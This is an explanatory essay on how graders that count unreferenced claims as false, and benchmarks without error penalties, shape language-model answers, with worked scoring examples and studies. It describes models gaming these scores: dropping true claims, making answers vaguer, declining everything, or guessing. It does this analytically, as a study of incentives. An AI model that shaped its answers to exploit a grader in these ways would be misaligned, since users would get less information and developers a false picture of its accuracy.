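# Treating unreferenced claims as false, and the incentive toward vague answers

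## What it means to count an unreferenced claim as false

Developers of language models have too many answers to check by hand, so they use automatic graders to judge whether the statements in them are correct. A grader is a program, usually another language model, that compares an answer with trusted material called the *reference*, such as an encyclopedia article, a set of search results, a caption written by a person, or a list of known faults in a piece of code. No reference contains every truth about its subject, so each grader needs a rule for statements that the reference neither supports nor contradicts. Many graders count them as wrong. This rule affects test scores, and when developers also train models on those scores, it may push the models towards answers that are shorter, vaguer or closer to the reference.

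A reference might read, "Kilimanjaro is a mountain in Tanzania. Its highest point, Uhuru Peak, stands 5,895 metres above sea level. Hans Meyer and Ludwig Purtscheller first reached the top in 1889." A model's answer might read, "Kilimanjaro is in Tanzania. It is 6,200 metres high. It has three volcanic cones." The grader splits the answer into *claims*, statements it can check one at a time, and gives each a verdict.

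| Claim | Matching text in the reference | Verdict | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilimanjaro is in Tanzania | "a mountain in Tanzania" | supported | yes |
| It is 6,200 metres high | "5,895 metres" | contradicted | no |
| It has three volcanic cones | none | unreferenced | yes |

The claim about the cones is true, but a grader with only this reference cannot tell it from the false claim "It has five volcanic cones". *Closed-world scoring* counts both as wrong. *Open-world scoring* leaves them undecided, ignores them or checks them elsewhere.

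*Precision* is the share of an answer's claims that the grader accepts. Here it is one third under closed-world scoring, and one half if the grader ignores the claim about the cones. *Recall* is the share of the wanted content that the answer contains. If the wanted content is the four facts in the reference (the country, the name of the peak, the height and the first ascent), recall is one quarter. *Detail level* is the number of supported claims in the answer, which here is one. *Specificity* is how much a single claim rules out, so "1889" is more specific than "the 1880s".

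*Coverage* is the probability that the reference supports a given true claim. Suppose a geographer lists forty true claims about Kilimanjaro and the reference supports four of them. Coverage is 10%. A model that picked its claims at random from the geographer's list would make only true claims, but would average 10% precision under closed-world scoring.

People often confuse "faithful" with "factual". A claim is *faithful* if the given source supports it and *factual* if it is true. The claim about the three cones is factual but not faithful. If the reference misprinted the height and a model copied it, the model's claim would be faithful but wrong. Researchers who study summaries often use "hallucination" for any unfaithful content, even if it is true.

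The model in the example could raise its closed-world precision from one third to one half by deleting a true sentence. If the reference also mentioned the cones, deleting that sentence would no longer raise the score, but an answer containing only "Kilimanjaro is in Tanzania" would still have perfect precision. Incomplete references therefore create only part of the incentive to say less. The rest comes from scoring precision without giving credit for information.

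### The closed-world assumption

The term "closed-world assumption" comes from database theory. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977) asked what a program should conclude when a database has no entry on a question. Under the open-world assumption, the program gives only the answers it can prove from the stored facts. Under the closed-world assumption, it also treats any simple positive statement it can't prove as false.

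One of the paper's examples has four teachers, three students and a table with four entries showing who teaches whom. If a user asks which teachers do not teach student B, the program cannot return any under the open-world reading, because the table contains no negative facts, but under the closed-world reading it returns the two teachers who have no entry for B. Without the closed-world assumption, someone would have to enter the eight teacher-student pairs that do not hold to get the same result, and in a database of realistic size the negative facts far outnumber the positive ones.

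The assumption suits an airline's timetable. The airline lists every flight it runs, so if the timetable has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, the flight does not serve that route. But Reiter required that "there are no gaps in our knowledge." If the school did not know whether a particular teacher taught a student, it could no longer leave negative facts out of the table and infer them from missing entries.

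Almost every page of an encyclopedia is incomplete. Editors leave things out for lack of space, interest or volunteers, so if an article about a mountain doesn't mention volcanic cones, that is only weak evidence that the mountain has none. FActScore, a measure that checks biographies claim by claim against Wikipedia, uses this kind of reference. Some parts of an encyclopedia are complete, such as a list of US presidents, but an account of the presidents' friendships has many gaps. For such mixed sources, logicians use the *local closed-world assumption*, which treats a missing claim as false only if somebody has declared the source complete for that kind of fact.

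Text raises a further difficulty, which Reiter showed with a small example. Suppose a database contains only the statement that A or B holds. The program can prove neither, so it treats both as false, which contradicts the database. A reference that dates a painting to "1503 or 1504" has the same form. A strict closed-world grader would reject both the answer "1503" and the answer "1504", although one of them is right according to the reference.

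### Documents that nobody judged

Researchers who compare search engines have faced this choice for decades. They use test collections, which consist of documents, search topics and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. The Cranfield experiments of the 1960s had 1,400 documents and 225 topics, few enough for people to judge every pair. Later collections were far larger. *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information* (Buckley and Voorhees, 2004) reports that the average collection from TREC, the long-running US Text Retrieval Conference, had 50 topics and about 800,000 documents.

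TREC's answer was *pooling*. The organisers merge the top-ranked documents from each competing system into a pool of one or two thousand per topic, and people judge only the pool. According to TREC's notes on its judgment files, human assessors did not judge the documents outside the pool, and the evaluation assumes that they are irrelevant. This is closed-world scoring applied to documents instead of claims. It did little harm to comparisons between systems while the pools were deep and many different systems contributed to them.

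Buckley and Voorhees wanted a measure that would hold up when judgments were sparse. Their *bpref* leaves unjudged documents out and looks only at how often a document that assessors judged irrelevant ranks above one that they judged relevant:

$$\text{bpref} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\left(1-\frac{n_r}{R}\right)$$

Here *R* is the number of documents that assessors judged relevant, the sum runs over those the system found, and *n_r* is the number of judged-irrelevant documents above document *r*, counting only the first *R* of them. Suppose *R* is 2 and a system returns, in order, a relevant document, an unjudged one, an irrelevant one and the second relevant one. The first relevant document contributes 1 and the second contributes 0.5, so bpref is 0.75. Precision over the same four results is 0.5, because precision counts the unjudged document as irrelevant. If ten more unjudged documents are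 added after the first result, precision over the top four falls to 0.25 while bpref stays at 0.75.

To test the measure, the two researchers randomly discarded more and more of the judgments in three TREC collections and reranked the competing systems each time. Scores on the standard measures kept falling, although the systems had not changed. A close variant of bpref ranked the systems in essentially the same order until half the judgments were gone in the noisiest collection and three quarters in another.

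Ignoring unjudged documents also has a risk, as Buckley and Voorhees pointed out. Bpref is sound if relevant and irrelevant documents at the same rank are equally likely to be in the pool. A novel system might return irrelevant documents of a kind that no pooled system returned, and bpref would not penalize it for them. Open-world scoring of claims has the same weakness, since a grader that skips unreferenced claims also skips invented ones.

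Closed-world scoring also errs in the opposite direction, against systems that find relevant passages earlier ones missed. In *Completing Missing Annotation*, Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026) rechecked seven widely used search datasets with 6,976 passages labelled relevant. Two language-model agents debated each candidate passage, and people settled the cases where the agents still disagreed. This process found another 29,824 relevant passages, and counting them changed the rank of 20 of 25 search systems. Newer and more elaborate systems had lost the most from the missing labels. The newly labelled passages made up 22.3% of the top ten results for the system with the highest share, compared with 14.6% for BM25, a classic keyword method.

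The damage varies a lot between collections. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) simulated it by treating documents as irrelevant if only one family of search systems had found them. This reversed the order of ten pairs of systems on a collection about COVID-19 but none on a set of everyday questions, probably because the families there found mostly the same documents. Judging the new documents whenever a new system arrived removed all 19 reversals in the study. The equivalent for claims is to check the unreferenced ones, which takes more work than either fixed rule.

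### A third label

Another option, used in fact-checking datasets, is to keep "not enough information" as a separate verdict. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 short claims that annotators labeled as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or lacking enough information there to decide. Of the roughly 145,000 training claims, 35,639 received the third label.

The line between "refuted" and "not enough information" depends on how much background knowledge a grader decides to use. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to choose "not enough information" for the claim "Shakira is Canadian" when the evidence was a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer, since a person can hold two citizenships. Yet they also say that a sentence calling Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island can refute "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". Both judgments require background knowledge about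 whether one fact rules out another. Even this dataset is closed-world in one respect, because its scoring penalizes systems for citing evidence that the annotators did not pick, although the annotators had found only about 72% of the evidence that experts found with no time limit.

The third label is also easily lost when others reuse the data. *TRUE* (2022), a study of automatic measures of factual consistency, reused FEVER's claims, labelling the supported ones consistent and all the rest inconsistent. Those labels suit a test of whether a claim agrees with a text, but a reader who took "inconsistent" to mean "false" would be wrong about a large part of the data.

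Language models use the third label, "not enough information", unevenly. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on claims about large databases. One database covers California schools, and it can't settle a claim that most families in a certain town prefer homeschooling. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never chose "not enough information" when the data settled a claim, but they failed to choose it for between a fifth and a third of the claims that the data couldn't settle. The open model Qwen3 chose it for about half of the claims that the data did settle.

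Those errors could come from poor searching or from a wrong view of missing information. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) separated the two by holding the facts fixed and changing only the rule. In one scenario, a service may go into production if it has passed its tests and has approval. It has passed its tests, but the prompt contains nothing about whether it has approval. The right answer to whether it may go into production is "unknown" under the open-world rule and "false" under the closed-world rule. Under the local rule, it is "false" if the prompt lists permission to deploy among the kinds of fact for which its information is complete, and "unknown" otherwise.

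Six models answered 320 such scenarios under all three rules. The correct answer depends on the rule in 192 of them, and a model got credit for one of these only if it was right under every rule. Llama 4 Scout scored 18.23% and Llama 4 Maverick, from the same company, scored 99.31%. The other four scored between 27% and 79%. Much of this was not visible in overall accuracy. Two baselines that always applied one fixed rule scored 70% and 90% overall, but 0% on the 192 scenarios. The most common mistake was to answer "unknown" when the prompt had declared the information complete.

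The scenarios come from templates, and none of the six models is from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the exact figures may not apply to the graders that developers use. But accuracy ranged from about 69% to nearly 100% even under the plain closed-world rule, which many grading prompts use, so there is reason to test a grader before relying on its instructions.

### Where the closed-world rule fits

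Closed-world scoring is the right rule when the task is to report only what a source contains. A summary of a witness statement misreports it by adding a detail the witness never gave, even if the detail is true. The same goes for the minutes of a meeting or an abstract of a clinical trial. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a checker should accept a scientific claim only if the evidence supports every part of it, and otherwise reject it. They contrast this with a permissive rule that rejects a claim only if the evidence contradicts it.

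In the experiments, Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected more claims when told to use the strict rule and accepted more when told to use the permissive one. It did not get better at telling sound claims from unsound ones, so under the strict rule it rejected more sound claims as well as more unsound ones.

In all these uses, the verdict "unsupported" describes whether a claim is faithful to the reference. This causes problems when a developer reads the verdict as "false", or applies it to a task where the user wanted to know about the world and the reference was only the most convenient thing to check against.

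### From scores to training

Scores matter more when they are used to train a model. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes answers, a grader gives each one a numerical *reward*, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. A common version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 64 in that work. The procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely. Only differences within the group count, so a grader that marked every answer down by the same amount would not affect training. Because of the division, small differences can count as much as large ones. The best answer in a group with rewards of 0.60, 0.60,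 0.60 and 0.64 gets the same result as the best answer in a group with 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0. If two answers are otherwise alike and one adds a true claim that the reference lacks, a closed-world precision score puts the answer with the extra claim lower, and training makes it less likely.

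## Why short and vague answers can score higher

Whether a claim helps or hurts a score depends on two probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that the claim is true, and let *c* be its coverage, the chance that the reference supports it if it is true. If the reference never supports a false claim, a closed-world grader accepts the claim with probability *pc*. For example, a claim that is 90% likely to be true and has 50% coverage passes 45% of the time, the same rate as a claim that is 45% likely to be true and is graded against a complete reference.

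### A birth date at three levels of detail

Suppose a model writes short biographies of little-known painters, and a grader checks them against an encyclopedia. The model can give a birth date as an exact day, a year or a decade. Its exact days are right 60% of the time, its years 75% and its decades 95%. Coverage is 0.70 for the day, 0.85 for the year and 0.95 for the decade. If an accepted claim earns one point and a rejected claim loses one, the expected score is

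$$pc-(1-pc)=2pc-1$$

| Answer | *p* | *c* | *pc* | Score with a complete reference | Score with this reference, closed-world | Score with this reference, unreferenced claims worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact day | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.42 | +0.20 | −0.16 | +0.02 |
| Year | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.64 | +0.50 | +0.28 | +0.39 |
| Decade | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | +0.90 | +0.81 | +0.85 |

The last column assumes that the encyclopedia contradicts every false date. If it has nothing on false dates as often as it has nothing on true ones, the score for the exact day rises to +0.14, but the decade still scores about +0.86.

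Gaps in the encyclopedia lower the score for giving the exact day from +0.20 to −0.16, so the model would do better to leave it out. But the decade scores highest in every column, even when the reference is complete. It leads the exact day by 0.70 with a complete reference and by about 0.97 under closed-world scoring with the real encyclopedia, so the gaps account for only a little over a quarter of the larger lead. The rest arises because the grader gives "in the 1880s" the same single point as "14 March 1884".

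Changing the points shows that these are separate causes. Suppose an accepted day earns three points, an accepted year two and an accepted decade one, while rejected claims still lose one. With a complete reference, the exact day now scores highest at 1.40, compared with 1.25 for the year and 0.90 for the decade. With the incomplete reference and closed-world scoring, the year scores highest at 0.91 and the day lowest at 0.68. The year still beats the day, 1.03 to 0.86, if unreferenced claims score 0, because a true date missing from the encyclopedia earns nothing. To fix that, the developer needs a fuller reference or a second source to check.

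A reader who would be badly misled by a wrong day may well prefer a vague answer, such as the decade, from a model that gets only 60% of days right. But *c* is a property of the encyclopedia, and it lowers the score of the exact day more than that of the decade regardless of how sure the model is or what the reader needs.

### Dropping true claims

A model can also avoid rejection by leaving claims out. Suppose an answer makes ten claims. The reference supports six, three more are true but unreferenced, and one is false. Closed-world precision is 0.60, while the share of claims that are true is 0.90. If the model drops the three unreferenced true claims, closed-world precision rises to 6/7, or 0.86. The share of claims that are true falls to the same 0.86, because the false claim is now one of seven instead of one of ten.

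Deleting the false claim instead would raise measured precision only to 0.67, the same score the model would get by deleting any one of the three true claims. The score therefore gives the model no particular incentive to find its mistake.

An open-world grader that skips unreferenced claims gives the answer 0.86 both before and after the three deletions if the reference contradicts the false claim. If the reference doesn't cover the false claim either, the grader skips all four unreferenced claims and gives a perfect score to an answer that contains an error. With a complete reference, the original answer scores 0.90, and the model can still raise that to 1.00 by keeping only high-confidence claims.

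Recall helps with this last problem. Developers often combine it with precision into *F1*, which is twice the product of the two divided by their sum. If the reference contains eight facts and the original answer covers six of them, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.67. An answer with only one of the supported claims has perfect precision but a recall of 0.125, so its F1 is 0.22. Yet dropping the three true claims missing from the reference still raises F1 from 0.67 to 0.80, because recall counts only facts in the reference and precision counts all other claims as errors.

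He, Yen and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of scoring in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*. They gave models a list of claims and asked for a text based only on those claims. In six tasks, such as writing a biography, the text had to include every claim and was scored by F1. In the other two, summarizing news articles and answering questions from long documents, the model could choose the relevant claims and was scored by precision. The closed-world rule suits all eight tasks because the list defines what may appear. But on the two precision tasks, leaving claims out does not lower the score. The news articles yielded about 31 claims each on average, and a summary that repeated only one of them would have received a perfect score.

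He and colleagues left the usefulness of an answer to a separate test of whether the model had followed its instructions. The problem came up again when they trained their own model. They made pairs of answers by randomly removing claims from the list and having the model write from what was left. Choosing at random which answer to prefer in training would have been enough to teach the model to stick to its list, but an answer written from a shortened list might no longer do what the user asked. They therefore chose by comparing the probability a second model assigned to each answer given the instruction.

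Some graders add up points over an answer instead of averaging them as precision does. If each claim gains or loses one point, a claim is worth adding only when *pc* is above one half, so *p* has to exceed 1/(2*c*). At a coverage of 0.70, the model should be at least 71% sure of a claim before making it. At a coverage of one half or less, no claim is worth making, however certain the model is. At the 10% coverage of the Kilimanjaro example, each true claim would lose 0.8 points on average, so a model would score best by writing nothing.

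Precision sets no fixed threshold for adding a claim. A further claim raises expected precision only if its chance of acceptance, *pc*, is higher than the average for the claims already there. If an answer's expected precision is 0.90, adding a claim with an 85% chance of acceptance lowers it. The best strategy is therefore to state only the single safest claim, whether or not the reference is complete. Several teams have since trained models on precision scores of this kind, and the length and detail of those models' answers are the real test of whether models learn this strategy.

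### When the penalty cancels out

An incomplete reference doesn't always distort training. In GRPO, a penalty has no effect if it lowers every reward in a group by the same amount. It also has no effect if it shrinks all the differences between rewards by the same factor, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels that factor.

For the birth dates, take the scoring that gives three points for an accepted day, two for a year and one for a decade. Suppose that one group contains one answer of each kind, and that each answer receives its expected reward. The numbers below are the adjusted rewards that GRPO would use. A positive number makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

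| Coverage | Exact day | Year | Decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete reference | +1.03 | +0.32 | −1.35 |
| 0.80 for all three | +1.03 | +0.32 | −1.35 |
| 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95 | −1.25 | +1.19 | +0.06 |

Training still favors the same answer as it would with a complete reference if the reference misses a fifth of the true claims at every level of detail. But if the reference misses more of the claims that give an exact day, the model learns to avoid that answer.

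If every accepted claim earned one point, however, the numbers in the third row would be almost the same as with a complete reference, because the decade would already be far ahead. Claims missing from the reference therefore matter most to a developer who already rewards detail.

The penalty cancels only if it falls on every answer in the group, and an answer that gives no date avoids it. Under the one-point scoring, giving no date earns 0. Giving an exact day earns +0.20 with a complete reference but −0.04 with a coverage of 0.80 at every level, so leaving out the date scores higher in the second case. The reference for each question is also fixed, so answers that mention a fact it lacks are penalized every time that question comes up. If the missing facts have nothing in common from one question to the next, the model has no general habit to learn, so the penalties make training noisier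 but do little lasting damage.

The damage comes when reference coverage varies with something the model can learn to recognise. Specificity is the clearest case, and its effect on coverage is almost a matter of logic. A reference that supports an exact day also supports the year and the decade, but many references support only the decade. As long as the grader draws these inferences, making a true claim vaguer can't lower its chance of being supported and will often raise it.

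True claims about obscure subjects are also more likely to be missing from a reference. Encyclopedias, for example, have longer articles on famous people than on obscure ones, so a model could learn to keep to the famous parts of a subject. It could also learn to avoid new ideas and findings, because a reference can't contain what its writers didn't know or hadn't thought of. In the study by Ban and colleagues, newer search systems lost the most from missing labels for the same reason.

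### Rewriting claims until they pass

In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) deliberately make answers vaguer. Their method rewrites an uncertain claim in less and less specific terms until it is probably true. They wanted an alternative to the two usual ways of handling doubt, which are refusing to answer and adding words like "possibly". Their experiments also show how much a factuality score can rise simply because a model makes less specific claims.

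The method samples 100 answers to a question from Llama 3 8B, a small open model. A language model then groups answers that mean the same thing, and the largest group supplies the original answer. Starting with that group, the method builds larger sets by adding the groups closest in meaning to those already included. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, it would add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often, because neighbouring years are easier to describe together. For each set, GPT-4o writes a claim that covers the answers in it and excludes the rest. For example, if the candidates for the largest US city are New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, and the set contains only the first two, the claim would be that the largest US city is on the coast.

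GPT-4o often ignored false answers in the set, so the researchers told it to describe the beliefs of an agent that makes mistakes. In the last step, they used questions with known answers to find how wide the sets must be to statistically guarantee an error rate below a chosen limit.

One question was where the singer Pepi Litman was born. The original answer was Kyiv, which was wrong. The first rewrite was "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", which was also wrong. The second rewrite dropped "central or eastern", and the grader accepted it.

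That verdict depended on the grading rule. The questions came from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, and from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Many graders for such tests reject an answer that is less specific than the known one. Jiang and colleagues changed the grading prompt to accept any answer that was relevant and consistent with the known answer. Under this rule the small model, with no added knowledge of the answers, overtook GPT-4o, which gets 38.2% of SimpleQA right.

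To find out what the rewriting cost, they measured how informative each claim was. Their measure, conditional pointwise mutual information, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the claim given what the question already contains:

$$\text{information}=-\log P(\text{claim}\mid\text{question})$$

An estimator supplies the probability, and the researchers replaced people's names with "PersonX" so that it couldn't use information about those people. Less probable claims score higher. If a painter could equally well have been born on any day of a given century, the exact day would score about 10.5 with natural logarithms, the year 4.6 and the decade 2.3. On both question sets, information fell steadily as factuality rose. When the researchers simply told the model to rewrite an answer until it was confident enough, it tended to go straight to claims with little content.

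The researchers also tested the idea on FActScore, which checks biographies against Wikipedia. They trained versions of Llama 3 8B on 3,770 examples of rewriting, then had them generalize the individual claims in a set of biographies. Because they consider standard FActScore susceptible to trivial claims, they used a filter that selects informative ones. Scores still rose with every trained version, although the rewritten biographies contained no new information.

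This method at least bases the choice of how vague to be on the model's own uncertainty. If its hundred samples agree, the claim stays specific. A closed-world precision score with poor reference coverage doesn't take that uncertainty into account, and would favour the vaguer claim even when the model is certain of the exact one.

The credit for detail has to be in proportion to the penalty for error. Using the information measure itself as the reward can give too much credit for detail and so encourage guessing. Suppose an accepted date earned 10.5 points if it gave the exact day and 2.3 if it gave only the decade, while a wrong date lost one point. Even with a complete reference, a model that was 95% sure of the decade would score higher on average by giving an exact day whenever that day had more than a 27% chance of being right. At that threshold, the exact day would be wrong nearly three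 times out of four.

Declining to answer is the extreme case of a vague answer. TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021, tests models on questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. It counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "I have no comment" to every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness. TruthfulQA therefore scores informativeness separately, and also counts the answers that are both truthful and informative. In the terms used above, "I have no comment" has a *p* of 1 and needs no support from a reference.

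### The opposite pressure

Many tests push models the other way, towards specific answers they can't back up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most influential benchmarks work like an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. The paper gives the example of a student who bluffs on a question about a date by writing "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn".

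On such a test, the painter's exact day would be worth 0.60, since the questions come with known answers. If the question asks for the day, the decade would earn nothing, even though it did best under every version of the one-point scoring above. The results differ because a claim-by-claim precision grader accepts any supported statement, however general, while a short-answer grader accepts only one particular fact.

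Kalai and colleagues looked at ten evaluations that appear on popular leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which that reply could score lower than a fair answer with factual errors. They conclude that adding a few hallucination tests won't be enough as long as the main tests reward guessing.

They trace the errors themselves to an earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model can learn a fact with no pattern behind it, such as a birthday, only if the fact appears often enough. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model fresh from this stage will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A birthday that appears only in a single obituary is probably also missing from an encyclopedia. For obscure facts, then, *p* and *c* tend to be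 low together, so short-answer tests encourage a model to guess at the same facts that closed-world precision encourages it to leave out.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The last two rows of the table follow from the first three.

| Result on SimpleQA | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
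|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Correct, as a share of questions attempted | 43% | 21% |
| Correct minus wrong, in percentage points | −4.8 | −56.2 |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scores higher on precision, but a model that answered one easy question and declined the rest would score higher still.

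Kalai and colleagues propose an old remedy, deducting points for errors, and add that the prompt should state the deduction. If the penalty is *L* points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *t* = *L*/(1+*L*), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three.

They tried this on four models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a simple method for reducing errors, in which the model answers twice, compares its answers, and abstains if they disagree. When the prompt stated no penalty, the method lowered all four models' accuracy, in Gemini's case from 71% to 61%, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated how the test would score errors and abstentions, the method improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. Without the method, all four models scored below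 zero at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have done better to abstain from every question.

The experiment shows which choices each scoring rule favours, but not how far benchmark scores have shaped the models people use, because it involved no training. The proposed penalty also depends on coverage, *c*. SimpleQA has a known answer for each question, so *c* is close to 1 and the penalty works as intended. When answers are open-ended and the reference is incomplete, *p* multiplied by *c* must exceed the threshold *t*, so *p* must exceed *t*/*c*. With a coverage of 0.70 and a penalty of three points, *p* would have to exceed 1.07, which is impossible, so a penalty that discourages guessing on a short-answer test could lead a model to make no claims under a closed-world grader.

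Leading models still differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing company, created AA-Omniscience, a 6,000-question test, because grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models, and the labs that train them, to attempt every question. The test's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the right answer. When the test launched in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly.

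Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports late-October rates on a revised version of the test of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

A developer can reduce guessing without making the model less accurate. On the version of the test in use in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The rate means little by itself, though. The lowest in Artificial Analysis' September listing, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that could achieve it by declining almost everything it didn't know. The company's main index for the test therefore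 rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones, and doesn't penalize declining. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 on that index and Argon scores 46. Gemini 4 Carbon guesses more often, but it gets 58% of the questions right, compared with 48% for Argon.

A model that often guesses can also omit important information. GPT-6.2 Sol, with its rate of 55%, scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software projects, and Artificial Analysis attributed the drop to the model omitting key facts more often. OpenAI has not published the model's training rewards, so something other than scoring could have caused the omissions.

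## Summaries checked against the source article

Unlike a short-answer question, which has one known answer, an article has many good summaries, so developers often grade a summary by checking whether the article supports it. Language researchers call this kind of support *entailment*, meaning that somebody who read and believed the first text would conclude that the second is true. An entailment classifier takes the article and the summary and assigns one of three labels: "entailment" if the article supports the summary, "contradiction" if the two conflict, and "neutral" if neither applies. These labels correspond to the verdicts supported, contradicted and unreferenced.

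Many graders then merge "neutral" and "contradiction" into one failing label, "non-entailment", which makes the check closed-world. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, tested graders on data from the travel company Expedia. One summary of a customer-service chat correctly gave the price of a booking as 1,078.84 Canadian dollars. The researchers had GPT-4o write one version that gave the price as 899.50 dollars, and another that kept the right price but added that this was roughly the cost of a new iPhone 14. On the study's five-point scale, the correct score for both was 1, the lowest, even though the wrong price could mislead a customer about a bill and the remark about the phone is at worst irrelevant.

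### Additions in summaries of BBC news

Much of the evidence on added material comes from XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Each summary is the journalist's opening sentence, which the dataset's makers removed from the article. If the journalist gave a person's first name or job title only in that sentence, the remaining text doesn't support that detail.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, collected five summaries of each of 500 of these articles, one by the journalist and four by different models. Three trained annotators marked every phrase that the article did not support, and noted whether it misrepresented the article or added to it. Depending on the model, between 63% and 72% of summaries had added material that all three annotators marked, as did 73% of the journalists' summaries.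 A strict grader that also counted misrepresentations would have failed 77% of the journalists' summaries and, depending on the model, between 73% and 79% of the models'.

When Maynez and colleagues ran an entailment classifier on the journalists' summaries, it labelled 33% entailed, 47% neutral and 20% contradictory. Treating neutral summaries as contradictory would have raised a grader's rejection rate from 20% to 67%.

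The annotators then used the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to check whether the models' unsupported summaries were true. They skipped the journalists' summaries, which the researchers presumed to be true. The best of the four models started from BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text. It added material in 64.1% of its summaries, but only about one in ten of those summaries was true. For the weakest model, about one in thirty was true. The researchers concluded that over 90% of the added material was wrong.

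In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) got a very different figure from the same dataset. They labelled 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 summaries by BART, another pretrained model. Of these, 15.5% were true additions and 14.8% were false ones, so slightly more than half of the additions were true. In one case the article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and BART called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker.

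| | Maynez and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model summaries | 2,000, from four models | 800, from BART |
| What annotators judged true or false | the whole summary | each name, place, date or number |
| Treatment of doubtful cases | not true unless all three annotators agreed | false if a search found nothing either way |
| True share | about 6% of summaries with additions | 51% of added items |

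Most of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counted. The 2020 study counts a summary with one true addition and one false one as false, while the later study counts each addition separately. Maynez and colleagues give an example in which a model correctly added that a London mayoral election took place in 2016 but called the candidate "Zac Goldwin" instead of Zac Goldsmith. The later study also counted errors only in names, places, dates and numbers, which excludes errors such as a claim that somebody won an election that had not yet taken place. BART may also have contained more factual knowledge than the earlier models, since the pretrained model in the 2020 study made the largest share of true additions. Neither study separates these effects.

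The 51% may also be too low, because the annotators labelled an added name or number false when they found nothing about it online. This amounts to closed-world scoring with the web as the reference.

Cao and colleagues then trained a summarizer with a penalty for false additions only. They judged which additions were false by comparing the probability that a model gave to a name with and without access to the article. With the heavier of two penalties, the share of names and numbers that did not appear in the article fell from 42.0% to 32.8%, while the share that were true additions rose slightly, from 21.4% to 22.4%. However, the figures for true additions came from the same classifier that supplied the penalty, and in a separate test only 61% of the items it called true additions really were.

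### Whether graders can recognise true additions

A more lenient rule needs a grader that can distinguish between claims the article supports, true additions and false additions. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, built a test of this with 1,336 summaries. They started with correct summaries and left about a third unchanged. To each of the others, they added a description of a person or thing it mentioned. The description was either true or belonged to something else. For example, a summary that mentioned Belfast might gain the words "a city of the United Kingdom" or "a city in America".

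Random guessing gives an F1 of 0.32, averaged over the three categories. GPT-4o scored 0.46 using its own knowledge and 0.50 with the best of several methods for looking up evidence. Larger models did not always do better. Most of the methods detected false additions well, and the main difficulty was with true ones.

The researchers examined 30 of GPT-4o's mistakes. In 19 of them, it labelled the summary as fully supported, either because it relied on prior knowledge or because it treated the added words as coming from the article. In nine others, it labelled an addition false for lack of evidence. Looking up evidence corrected about half of the 19. All the additions have the same grammatical form and the models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current graders, but the mistake itself also occurs elsewhere.

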